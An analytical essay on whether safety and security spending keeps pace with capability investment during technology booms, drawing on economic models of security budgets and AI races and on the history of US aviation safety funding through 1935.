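# Does safety and security spending keep pace when capability investment surges?

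## What counts as safety spending and how a lag would show

An investment boom in a new technology is a period of years when companies, investors and governments sharply raise spending on making it more powerful or more widely used. Aviation had one after the First World War, chemicals after the Second, biotechnology from the 1970s and the internet in the late 1990s. Artificial intelligence is in one now. New technologies also bring crashes, leaks and theft, which somebody usually pays to prevent. This protective spending can rise with the boom, some years later, or only after a disaster.

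The difference matters because people can get hurt while protection catches up. It also matters for regulation. *How to pace the US frontier*, from a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, proposes that the US government require AI companies to devote a minimum fraction of their computing, for example 25 percent, to safety research. The effectiveness of such a rule would depend on how it defines safety research.

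### Three kinds of spending and their borderline cases

Capability investment is money, staff or compute used to make a technology more powerful or more widely used. Compute is the processing done by AI chips, measured in chip-hours or by its cost. Safety spending is money, staff or compute used mainly to prevent harm from the technology, whether by accident, misuse or malfunction. Security spending protects systems and their contents from attackers and thieves.

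A bigger engine is clearly capability spending, a parachute safety spending and a padlock security spending, but brakes are harder to classify. The economist Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, remarked that cars travel faster than they otherwise would because they have brakes, so money spent on brakes buys speed as well as safety. The industrial study *Safety and Production* describes a similar case in a factory. For fifteen years two workers ran a foot-powered press at five impressions a minute, and occasionally one of them lost most of a hand. Guards made it possible to run the press at nine impressions a minute, 80 percent more. The guards were installed because of the accidents, so by motive they are safety spending, but anyone looking only at the output figures would call them capability investment.

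Safety spending is hard to count when it also produces something of commercial value, as when a filter catches both pollution and something the factory can sell. Under survey instructions from the US Environmental Protection Agency, EPA (2018), factories record the value of what they recover, minus extra processing costs, and leave out anything they would have recovered without pollution rules.

Security spending is also hard to separate out, because some network equipment comes with protective features built in. Gartner (2016), a technology research and advisory firm, warned that security budgets miss these features and the hours of staff who do security work part-time. It said many organisations do not know how much they spend on security.

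Statisticians who measure environmental spending have struggled for decades to decide what counts, and their usual answer is a purpose test. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, counts activities whose main purpose is to prevent, reduce or eliminate pollution and other environmental damage. But purposes are hard to observe, and *Measuring the green economy* (McDowall and Fuchs, 2025) points out that the official guidance ends up relying on a product's "technical nature", meaning whether it is suited to reducing environmental damage, regardless of motive. That test lets in far more and also forces arbitrary choices. European guidance classifies electric cars under air and climate protection, for example, so a researcher looking under energy saving won't find them. McDowall and Fuchs prefer attaching several tags to each item, as patent offices do with inventions.

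This problem is worse in AI research than in pollution control. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and doubts that a regulator could tell the two apart. It proposes requiring companies to publish whatever they do with their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay for all of it and share the results with its competitors. The drawback is that companies may keep their best code out of the published experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant to real systems.

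*Safetywashing* (2024) tries to separate safety research from capability research by measurement instead. It compared scores on AI safety tests with general ability across dozens of models, and many of the safety scores rose with general ability and training compute. Its proposed definition of safety research includes only goals that can be empirically separated from general capability gains. This is much stricter than a purpose test and would probably exclude the brake. It seems more workable to sort spending by main purpose, tag the dual-purpose items, and compute totals with and without them. If moving the tagged items changes the conclusion, the data are not enough to answer the question.

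### Four yardsticks

Once the items have labels, there are four ways to compare safety spending with capability investment: the level of spending, the safety share, the growth rates and the delay in years.

The level of safety spending is the amount spent per year. It nearly always rises in a boom, and it can rise without anyone deciding to give safety a higher priority. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models an AI company whose stock of compute doubles every six months. A safety team with a constant 5 percent of that stock has twice as much compute after six months.

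The safety share is safety spending divided by a stated total. It corrects for the size of the boom, but the choice of total can make the spending look small or large. The longest-running precedent is the US survey of pollution abatement costs, which the Census Bureau ran almost every year from 1973 to 1994. *PACE Survey* (Ross, Gallaher and colleagues, 2004) reports that manufacturers in 1990–94 spent an average of 0.9 percent of the value of their shipments on abatement, while abatement equipment made up over 7 percent of their investment. The numerators also differ, since the larger figure leaves out running costs.

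Comparing the growth rates of safety spending and total spending shows which way safety's share is moving, but either rate alone can mislead badly. According to the *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) from IANS, a research firm that surveys corporate security chiefs, security budgets grew 17 percent in 2022, while their share of IT spending stayed flat at 9.9 percent. In 2023 the budgets grew only 6 percent, but the share jumped to 11.6 percent. Growth rates also hide the starting point, so a safety team that goes from two people to four has doubled but is still small.

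The spending lag is the number of years between a surge in capability investment and the return of the safety share to its earlier level, or to a level that people later come to accept. It is the most direct measure of whether spending keeps pace, but also the easiest to manipulate, because somebody has to choose the start date and what counts as recovery. It also does not measure how far the share fell. A drop from 10 percent to 9 has the same lag as a drop from 10 percent to 1 if both last five years. If the share has not yet recovered, the lag can only be reported accurately as a minimum.

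### A worked example

Suppose a company starts with 100 units of capability investment and 10 of safety spending. Capability investment then quadruples each year, while safety spending doubles.

| Year | Capability investment | Safety spending | Safety as share of capability | Spending needed to keep 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 400 | 20 | 5% | 40 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 40 | 2.5% | 160 |
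| 3 | 6,400 | 80 | 1.25% | 640 |

Safety spending can grow fast and still fall behind capability spending. If it doubles each year while capability spending quadruples, then after three years it is eight times larger, but its share has fallen from 10% to 1.25%. In general, the share after *t* years equals the starting share times (safety growth factor ÷ capability growth factor)^*t*, here 10% × (2/4)³.

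If capability investment stops growing after year 3 and safety spending keeps doubling, safety spending reaches 640 in year 6 and its share returns to 10 percent, a spending lag of six years. If capability investment instead slows to doubling each year, both budgets grow at the same rate and the share stays at 1.25 percent indefinitely. If capability investment keeps quadrupling, safety spending would have to grow eightfold every year after year 3 to bring the share back to 10 percent by year 6.

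Safety spending can also be measured against the company's wage bill. Suppose the wage bill started at 200 and doubled each year, because most of the new capability money went on chips. Safety spending is 5 percent of the wage bill in both year 0 and year 3, so this measure shows no change.

The choice of total can change safety's share just as much. Gan assumes that a company initially uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Safety then gets 5 percent of all compute, about 9 percent of research compute (the compute used to develop models) and 10 percent as much as capability research. If the company doubles its chips and uses all the new ones to serve customers, safety falls to 2.5 percent of all compute but still gets 10 percent as much as capability research.

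In real budgets too, whether security spending appears to lag depends on what it is compared with. In the IANS survey of 587 security chiefs, average security budgets grew 4 percent in 2025 and held steady at 0.69 percent of revenue, but fell from 11.9 to 10.9 percent of IT spending. The share of revenue was steady only on average, and 47 percent of the security chiefs said their company's revenue had grown faster than their security budget.

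Dividing one published average by another is a poor way to calculate safety's share of spending. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports a 2026 benchmark in which IT averages 3.9 percent of revenue and security 0.75 percent. Those figures would put security at about 19 percent of IT spending, but the same benchmark reports 5.8 percent. The discrepancy may arise because different companies answered different questions, or because a few unusual companies skewed the averages.

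### Why a low share does not prove underspending

The need for safety spending does not have to grow in step with capability investment, partly because one safety measure can cover many units. A share of 1.25 percent is therefore not necessarily alarming, though it might be. The AI Futures Project distinguishes safety research that a company does ahead of time from protection at runtime, such as monitoring a model while it works. Greater use raises the cost of monitoring but mostly doesn't add to the cost of research problems that are already solved.

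The miners' safety lamp is a good example. The chemist Humphry Davy began intensive work on explosive gas in mines in October 1815, and his lamp passed its first underground test on 9 January 1816 (James 2015, *Safety Underground*). He did not patent it. Three months of laboratory work must have cost a tiny fraction of what mine owners were investing, yet deaths per million tons of coal in north-east England fell steeply after 1815. The lamp was also a brake in Schumpeter's sense, because it let owners work deeper seams with more gas in them, which raised both output and the number of dangerous places to dig.

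Low spending can also be a sign of competence. Among the fifth of organisations that spent the smallest share of their IT budget on security, Gartner found some that were insecure and underspending, and others with simple, well-run systems that had fewer vulnerabilities.

The need for safety spending can also grow faster than investment, in which case even a constant share is too little. In Gan's model, the danger from AI rises with its capability, and safety knowledge accumulates and reduces every later hazard, so early spending protects more than the same amount spent late. The share alone doesn't show whether a company's safety spending is keeping up with the need. That takes evidence about harm, or about cheap precautions that nobody bought. How much safety spending is worth its cost is a separate economic question.

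Harm rates also depend on what they are measured against. *Safety and Production* describes a period in which workers faced more hazard per hour, but output per hour rose much faster, so hazard per unit of output fell.

A falling share can also reflect changes in how spending is labelled. Pollution spending became harder to count when factories went from adding equipment, such as a scrubber on a chimney, to redesigning the whole process, because the environmental part of the cost was now included in a larger project. Ross and colleagues note that abatement investment per dollar of value added fell over time while regulation generally got stricter, and suggest that companies may have found the spending harder to label. Becker and Shadbegian (2007), who helped to rebuild the survey, describe the same problem in *Issues and Challenges in Measuring Environmental Expenditures by U.S. Manufacturing*.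 In a trial covering 2004, abatement running costs were lower relative to shipments than in 1994 in all 15 industries they compared. They could not tell whether costs had fallen or factories were leaving some out, and the typical industry figure was based on only 17 plants.

Reported spending can understate or overstate the true cost of safety. Ross and colleagues review a study of steel mills which found that each visible dollar of environmental cost was associated with nine or ten dollars of total cost, most of it in other accounts. Another study, of Los Angeles refineries, found that abatement investment had raised productivity, so its stated cost was too high. A mature technology with safety designed into it could therefore show the same declining share of safety spending as one whose safety was neglected.

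### What would make a lag structural

A lag in safety spending is structural if the incentives of a boom produce it. Structural lags should recur in other booms, even when the machines, laws and managers are different. A lag can instead come from circumstances, for example because nobody yet knows how to make the technology safe, or because a government happens to cut its inspectors just as the money arrives.

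If the lag is structural, the safety share should start to fall when the capability money arrives, fall further in steeper booms, and recover when incentives change, for instance because a new law passes or the boom ends. If the lag is circumstantial, the share should recover once the circumstances causing it pass, even if the boom continues.

Schumpeter offers a respectable argument that no lag should appear. He held that practically any investment requires safeguarding activities, and that these support expansion. But his examples are insurance, patents, secrecy and long contracts, which all protect the investor, whereas much safety spending protects other people. If that difference is what matters, a company's security spending on its own assets should keep pace better than its safety spending on behalf of outsiders. Comparing the two within a single boom would partly test the structural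 explanation.

### What four past booms can show

Aviation, chemicals, biotechnology and the dot-com years are a small, non-random sample. The booms that people study tend to be the ones that ended in famous disasters, so if spending lags make disaster more likely, the sample will overstate how common lags are. In a hypothetical set of twenty booms, ten have a lag, and disaster follows four of those and one of the others. A historian who studies only the five disasters finds a lag in four out of five, although only half of the twenty booms had one. Disaster will also seem to be what usually closes a lag, because a lag that closes quietly leads to no public inquiry.

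Mining history fits this pattern. James builds his account around two explosions, at Felling in 1812, where 92 men and boys died, and at Haswell in 1844, where 95 did. Felling led to a society for preventing mine accidents, which approached Davy, and his lamp was first used underground three and a half years after the explosion. The delay is more than a decade if measured from the rise in mining deaths in the first years of the century. But even a widely publicized disaster doesn't reliably bring safety spending. Haswell drew the attention of Friedrich Engels and the illustrated press, and the government sent two eminent scientists to the inquest. They recommended drawing the gas out through special conduits, but the proposal failed in Parliament after a dispute over the expense.

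Four cases can still show when capability money arrived, when safety money followed, who paid and what made them pay. A single boom in which the safety share held up would refute the claim that every boom produces a lag. But four cases can't show how common lags are or how long they typically last. They also aren't independent, since all four are largely American and the later industries inherited laws and habits from the earlier ones, so a lag in all four would be weaker evidence than a lag in four unrelated cases.

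## Economic reasons safety spending may trail investment

Economists have modelled how much a single company, a group of rivals and a whole society would spend on protection. Their models give several reasons to expect this spending to lag in an investment boom, and some reasons to expect it to keep pace.

### One company and its own losses

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who decide to incur it. When a factory leaks gas, for example, the company loses some product and perhaps some equipment, but the leak may also harm the neighbours' health. A company that cares only about profit will keep spending on prevention until another dollar saves it less than a dollar. It will ignore the neighbours' losses unless something makes it pay for them. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a report by the White House Council of Economic Advisers,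 applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity. Because cyberattacks also harm outsiders, a company may rationally spend less on security than would be best for society.

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how such a company would choose its budget. The company has some information to protect, such as a customer list. *L* is the money it would lose in a breach, multiplied by the probability that someone attacks. The vulnerability *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security, so its expected loss is *vL*. If it spends a further *z*, the probability that an attack succeeds falls to *S*(*z*, *v*). Each extra dollar lowers this probability by less than the dollar before.

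The company chooses *z* to maximise [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*, the reduction in its expected loss minus what it spends on security. At the best *z*, one more dollar of security spending reduces the expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb solved for the best *z* in two families of curves, *S* = *v*/(*αz* + 1)^*β* and *S* = *v*^(*αz* + 1), where *α* and *β* measure how productive the spending is. In both families, the best *z* never exceeds *vL*/*e*, about 37 percent of the expected loss.

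The simplest case is *S* = *v*/(*z* + 1), with spending *z* and loss *L* in millions of dollars. The best amount to spend is then √(*vL*) − 1, or zero if the expected loss *vL* is below $1 million.

| Expected loss (*vL*), $ million | Best security spending, $ million | Spending as share of expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 20.7% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 24.7% |
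| 10 | 2.16 | 21.6% |
| 20 | 3.47 | 17.4% |

When the expected loss doubles from 5 million to 10 million, optimal spending rises by only 75 percent, because each additional dollar buys less protection. But when the expected loss doubles from 2 million to 4 million, optimal spending rises by 141 percent. A company that is only starting to own something worth stealing should therefore raise its security budget faster than its expected loss grows, so the model doesn't predict a lag in every boom.

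These formulas don't include the company's capability investment. If a company doubles that investment and its expected loss stays the same, its best level of security spending also stays the same, so security spending halves as a share of investment. If the expected loss also doubles, from 5 million to 10 million, security spending still falls by about an eighth as a share of investment, for example from 10 percent to 8.7 percent.

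Externalities make the gap larger. Suppose a breach carries an expected loss of 5 million for a company and another 15 million for its customers. Spending 3.47 million on security would be best for the company and its customers combined, but the company spends 1.24 million. That leaves its customers with an expected loss of 6.7 million instead of 3.4 million. A boom that brings a product to many more people could increase the customers' losses much faster than the company's own.

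Gordon and Loeb's second family of curves gives another reason for delay, one that doesn't involve outsiders. On these curves, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the company does better to spend nothing on protecting it. In one of their examples, with *L* at $400,000, the company should spend nothing if *v* is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. A new technology with many vulnerabilities could fall in the upper range, and its owner might reasonably wait until it becomes easier to protect.

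The 37 percent ceiling does not hold in general. Gordon and Loeb had left open whether it applies to every curve that meets their assumptions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* presents curves that meet them but where the best spending is close to 50 percent of the expected loss, or close to 100 percent if a technical smoothness condition is relaxed. Willemson credits Hausken with the first counterexamples, which departed further from the original assumptions. High ratios arise when money can remove a threat completely. If $4.9 million spent in steady steps eliminates an expected loss of $5 million, every dollar up to the last buys slightly more than a dollar of protection.

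So the ceiling is a poor guide for budgets. The finding that a company's spending follows its own expected loss is much more robust, but Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses, because a company facing ruin would probably pay extra to avoid the risk. Their model also covers only a single decision, so it can't show how long a company takes to adjust.

### Rivals

A careful company can lose the market to its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity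 between teams.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The extra danger lowers its expected payoff by only *ε*/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, because a team's safety level matters only if it wins. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. At this level, no team can do better by changing its safety alone.

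With *μ* and enmity *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams choose 1/5, which raises the chance to 80 percent. Two teams with half as much enmity would choose full safety. With enmity at 1, if both teams know their own and each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

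This model doesn't include money, so the effect of an investment boom depends on what the money changes. Safety falls if the boom attracts new teams, but rises if it increases *μ*, the importance of capability relative to cutting corners.

Safety work also uses resources that could go into speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) centres its model on this trade-off. In the model, companies divide limited resources between safety and being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more companies share the same pool of resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

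Giving every company more resources always speeds up arrival, but its effect on the danger reverses at a critical number of companies. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because companies can afford both speed and safety, but they raise the danger in a crowded industry. A surge of capability investment could therefore raise or lower safety, so the number of competitors is worth checking in each historical boom.

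Above the critical number, companies race even though they expect AGI to be bad for them on average. Dziuda argues that a catastrophe would harm them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

Competing companies can also pause together instead of racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking companies that choose their development speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Once the leading technology gets ahead of what safety measures can handle, a disaster can end both companies' profits. If the companies are level and only slightly past that point, both can pause without government involvement, but if they are too far past it, they race. That suggests restraint is easiest early in a boom, before safety has fallen far behind. However, racing throughout is also a stable outcome, even when safety improves almost as fast as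 the technology can.

This kind of cooperation probably requires each company to see what the other is doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper on compute, cites a finding by the economists Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safer, but in their model teams choose only once, so they can't respond to a rival's restraint.

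Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that an advantage to moving first can push competing companies to release AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a company may also hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments.

The racing mechanism has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a game chose between safe and unsafe development. Their appetite for risk did not fully explain their choices, which also depended on their early moves, their opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. The game makes the mechanism more believable but can't measure how strongly it affects real company budgets.

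### What a whole society would spend

Claiming that companies spend too little requires some idea of the right amount. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that amount for the risk that AI kills everyone. In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time extinction risk that comes at the end of a ten-year period.

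Jones's baseline puts that risk at 1 percent and assumes that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The baseline values each life at $10 million, a standard figure in US policy, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent.

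This result follows from the high value of life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person. Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

The best amount to spend depends on the assumptions. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, it falls to 5.9 percent of GDP. If people also valued a future population as large as today's, it rises to 29.5 percent. Across ten million simulations with different values, the average was 8.1 percent, but in a third of them the best amount was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

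More effective safety work doesn't always justify a bigger budget. Jones calculates that the best annual safety spending is 7.2 percent of GDP if spending a full year's GDP would remove a fifth of the removable risk. The best level rises to 15.8 percent if that sum would remove half the risk, but falls to 12.5 percent if it would remove four fifths, because the same reduction in risk then costs less.

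These results depend on guesses about how well safety spending works, for which nobody has good evidence. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion. At the same GDP, the 15.8 percent baseline would be about $4.7 trillion a year, and it's hard to see what safety work could absorb that much. The model provides decent support for spending a lot, but its exact percentages deserve little weight. They are also shares of GDP, so they don't show what fraction of its budget an AI company should spend on safety. Jones leaves open whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

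### Why richer societies may shift toward safety

The right amount of safety spending may also change as a society gets richer. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2013; journal version 2016) compares research to Russian roulette because it usually raises consumption but occasionally kills people. If success raises consumption by 2 percent and the chance of death is one in a thousand, the research is worth doing as long as people value a period of life at less than about 20 times their consumption in that period.

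As people get richer, extra consumption usually means less to them and staying alive means more. If a period of life is initially worth 5 times its consumption, then under the assumptions in Jones's later AI paper, this ratio rises to 11 when consumption doubles and to 23 when it doubles again. The same gamble is then no longer worth taking. But if the appeal of extra consumption fades slowly enough, the ratio never rises and the shift to safety never happens.

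*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) extended this to disasters that could end civilisation. In its model, the danger at any moment is proportional to *C*^*ε*/*H*^*β*, where *C* is total consumption and *H* is total safety spending. If *ε* is 1 and *β* is 0.5, quadrupling both consumption and safety spending doubles the danger, even though safety's share of spending hasn't changed.

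Aschenbrenner finds that if danger grows only moderately with the size of the economy, it first rises and later falls. Society goes through a "time of perils", when it can build dangerous technologies but isn't yet rich enough to want to spend much on safety. Faster growth raises the danger at first but improves the odds of long-run survival, because society gets through this period sooner. If danger grows too quickly with the size of the economy, a catastrophe is eventually unavoidable.

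Safety spending comes late in Aschenbrenner's model even though the model has no competing companies or externalities between them. A single planner makes the best choices for people who care more about the present than the future. So a lag in a historical boom wouldn't prove that competition or neglect caused it. But national wealth changes over decades, so this mechanism can't explain much of a lag that opens and closes within a few years.

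In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a successor to the earlier paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that stagnation isn't safe either, because some dangerous technologies already exist. The growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. A forum *Summary* of the philosopher Thorstad's work objects that Aschenbrenner's original model makes danger depend on consumption, when new technology is a more plausible source of the worst risks. Without the link to consumption, there is little reason to expect greater wealth to reduce the danger.

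### Who gives up compute, and when

Gan starts from the problem that an AI company that has to do more safety research must take the compute from either its customers or its capability research. The starting split of compute is again 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers.

Taking compute from customers worsens their service but doesn't delay new capabilities. If the compute comes from capability research instead, progress slows, which gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives but also exposes people to the dangers of each stage for longer. Halving capability research's share of compute lengthens Gan's 18-month development period by only 4.1 months, because the company's total compute keeps growing.

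Whether the compute should come from customers or from capability research depends on how much compute customers would get once that research is finished. If they would get more than 63.5 percent of the total, delaying the research would hurt them more than giving up compute now. Below that level, capability research should contribute too. Gan also considers the 2026 accounts of one frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. The company spent at least 73 percent of its compute budget on things other than serving paying customers. With those figures, taking compute from capability research would hurt customers less.

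In Gan's main scenario, developing AI at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. If customers give up services worth about two months of the development period and the company does more of the extra safety research early on, that risk falls to 51 percent. With a starting risk of 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

These figures are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year-long pause at the beginning would cut the risk to 40 percent, and acknowledges that this makes safety research productive in the model. If safety research is less productive than this, the benefit would be smaller.

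Early safety spending has a substantial advantage in Gan's scenario, where three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of capability development. Safety knowledge that halves the danger would remove half of the total if the company had it from the start, but only three eighths if the company gained it at the midpoint. Customers also lose less when safety research happens early, because the compute they give up becomes more valuable as models improve.

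Jones and Aschenbrenner reach the opposite conclusion about timing because, in their models, society spends a larger share on safety later, when it is richer. Gan attributes the difference to three assumptions: lost customer services count the same whenever they occur, the danger ends when the development period does, and safety learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount. The harm from a spending lag therefore depends partly on whether the danger is greatest during the boom or long after it.

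Public proposals usually just name a fraction. Bengio and colleagues (2024), whom Gan cites, called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI had already pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by 2023. The third proposed by Bengio and colleagues is a judgment about what responsible companies should spend, not the result of weighing costs against benefits.

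Gan's model can produce a similar number. If the safety share is constant and capability research isn't cut, the compute for safety comes from reducing service to customers. Safety then gets almost 15 percent of all compute, or about 23 percent of research compute. But that share depends on Gan's choice of how much service customers give up.

### Why a lag might not appear, or might not come from bad incentives

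Several forces can make a company treat other people's losses as its own. If a court made the company in the earlier example pay its customers' expected losses of 15 million, its best security spending would rise from 1.24 million to 3.47 million, the amount that is best for everyone. Concern for reputation can have a similar effect, and Gordon and Loeb already count lost future sales as part of the cost of a breach. Large buyers can also refuse products that lack certain protections. If these forces are strong, safety spending could keep pace with investment without any new law.

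Lawsuits and customer demand are imperfect incentives for safety, and they may be weaker during a boom. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent a disaster whose damages would exceed the company's assets, and booms bring in many young companies with few assets. Victims also have to trace the harm to its source, and buyers have to be able to judge safety before they pay, which are both harder when the technology is new.

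Competition can sometimes help safety too. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one company makes a believable promise to go slower and invest more in safety, its rivals slow down as well. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may sincerely want regulation, because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

Safety spending can also lag simply because hiring takes time. Suppose a company wants to spend 10 percent as much on safety as on capability, but needs a year to find and train the staff. Its safety spending is then always 10 percent of the previous year's capability investment. If capability investment doubles every year, safety spending stays at 5 percent of the current year's investment, and if it quadruples every year, at 2.5 percent. Safety spending returns to 10 percent a year after the growth stops.

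Incentives and a structural lag in hiring would produce the same spending pattern, so spending figures alone can't separate the two explanations. Unfilled safety jobs, rising pay for safety specialists and unspent safety budgets would point to slow hiring, while managers turning down requests for staff or money would point to incentives.

A company can reassign chips much faster than it can hire people. Gan quotes the frontier lab Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, customers and other uses. If safety researchers at such a company were short of compute for years, slow hiring would be a poor explanation for the shortage.

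## Aviation in the United States, 1918 to 1958

American civil aviation had two investment surges before the jet age. The first followed Charles Lindbergh's solo flight from New York to Paris in 1927, and the second followed the Second World War. In both, companies bought the aircraft, while the federal government paid for beacons, radio stations, inspectors and eventually air traffic controllers. One agency did most of this work under several names, from the Aeronautics Branch of 1926 to today's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its budget is the best continuous measure of safety spending, though it excludes the airlines' own spending.

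### Why the industry asked for regulation

The Post Office began flying mail in 1918, and crashes killed many of its early pilots. Night flying was especially dangerous. In February 1921 the Post Office sent two mail planes from New York and two from San Francisco to cross the country by day and night, while volunteers lit bonfires to guide them. Only one got through. Congress approved money to light the route, but the Harding administration soon cut it. Uninterrupted coast-to-coast service did not begin until 1 July 1924, when pilots could follow a line of beacons that included 250 gas lamps three miles apart, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

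Beacons, like Schumpeter's brakes, made travel faster as well as safer. The Lighthouse Service, which built many of the later ones, explained that the main advantage of flying was the time it saved, that saving time required night flying, and that the lights mainly served the mail schedules. A good part of the agency's budget therefore paid for both speed and safety. Spending on inspectors and accident investigators was more purely for safety, but the published totals don't list it separately.

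The aviation industry itself pressed for federal rules. Its leaders believed that aircraft could not reach their commercial potential unless the government improved and maintained safety standards, according to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*. A House committee on aviation, in a report printed by the U.S. Naval Institute (1926), also recommended a federal bureau to regulate and encourage commercial flying, with charted airways, emergency fields and a weather service. The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, writing traffic rules, investigating accidents and running the airways.

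The industry had a commercial reason to want this. Passengers couldn't judge an aircraft's wing or a pilot's training, so one operator's crash could frighten away other operators' customers too. In 1931 a Fokker F-10A crashed in Kansas, killing all eight people aboard, including the football coach Knute Rockne. Investigators found defective wing construction. Most of the grounded Fokkers eventually returned to service, but an FAA chronology attributes the model's downfall to lost public confidence and the cost of the inspections the government now required.

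### A safety budget that grew with the boom

Lindbergh's flight brought new money into aviation. Powerful financial groups backed Transcontinental Air Transport, founded in May 1928, and a holding company chartered in March 1929 brought together the airlines that became American Airways. Manufacturers brought out new models quickly. The Aeronautics Branch approved 38 aircraft types in fiscal 1928, which ended that June, and 123 in fiscal 1929.

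Safety spending rose too. According to FAA figures, the appropriation for its predecessor agency rose nineteenfold, from $550,000 in fiscal 1927 to $10.4 million in fiscal 1932. The agency's budget kept growing for almost three years after the stock market crash of October 1929 hit aviation shares. Its staff rose from 234 to 2,407, although FAA notes show that 897 of the 2,407 were part-time caretakers. The agency closed the last unlit gap in the transcontinental airway in January 1929 and finished marking the whole route by radio two years later.

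The agency started from almost nothing, so growth was easy, and it may have fallen behind at the height of the boom. Its approvals of new aircraft types more than tripled in fiscal 1929, while its staff grew by only 63 percent. Most deaths also happened outside the airlines. Of the 153 people killed in civil flying accidents in the first half of 1928, only six died in scheduled flying. Still, safety spending in the late 1920s appears much closer to keeping pace than to lagging for long.

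### The Depression cuts

The shortfall came when the government started economising. The agency's appropriation fell by 13 percent in fiscal 1933 (18 percent according to the FAA's chronology, whose yearly figures sometimes differ). Congress had recently made a smaller cut to the money for air mail contractors, from $20 million to $19 million, according to Time magazine. These payments were the airlines' main source of profit, so this comes close to comparing public spending on safety with public investment in capability.

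The agency's budget was even tighter in fiscal 1934. Congress voted $7.7 million, but the Bureau of the Budget allowed the agency to spend only $5.2 million, half the fiscal 1932 appropriation. The agency cut its regulation staff by 15 percent, put 14 of its aircraft in storage and made most applicants travel to the inspectors. It also halved the wattage of its rotating beacons to save about $75,000 a year.

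Air travel was still growing, and 1936 was the first year in which domestic airlines carried more than a million passengers. The agency's appropriation that fiscal year was about $5.70 per passenger. In 1932 it must have been more than $10 per passenger, since the airlines carried fewer than a million people that year.

The agency was going without even inexpensive precautions. Its lower budget per passenger might otherwise have been harmless, because a beacon costs the same whether ten planes pass it or a hundred. In November 1935 the agency agreed with the aviation industry that the country needed a uniform system of air traffic control, but it had no money to run one. The airlines set up the first control centre themselves, at Newark, and two more at Chicago and Cleveland. The government had promised to take over within 120 days but took almost eight months. Congress eventually provided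 $175,000 for the takeover, only about 3 percent of the agency's fiscal 1936 appropriation.

### The Cutting crash and the 1938 Act

On 6 May 1935 a Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) airliner crashed near Atlanta, Missouri, killing five of the eight people aboard, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Bureau of Air Commerce blamed the Weather Bureau's forecast and misjudgments by the pilot and TWA's ground staff. The Senate started its own inquiry under Royal Copeland.

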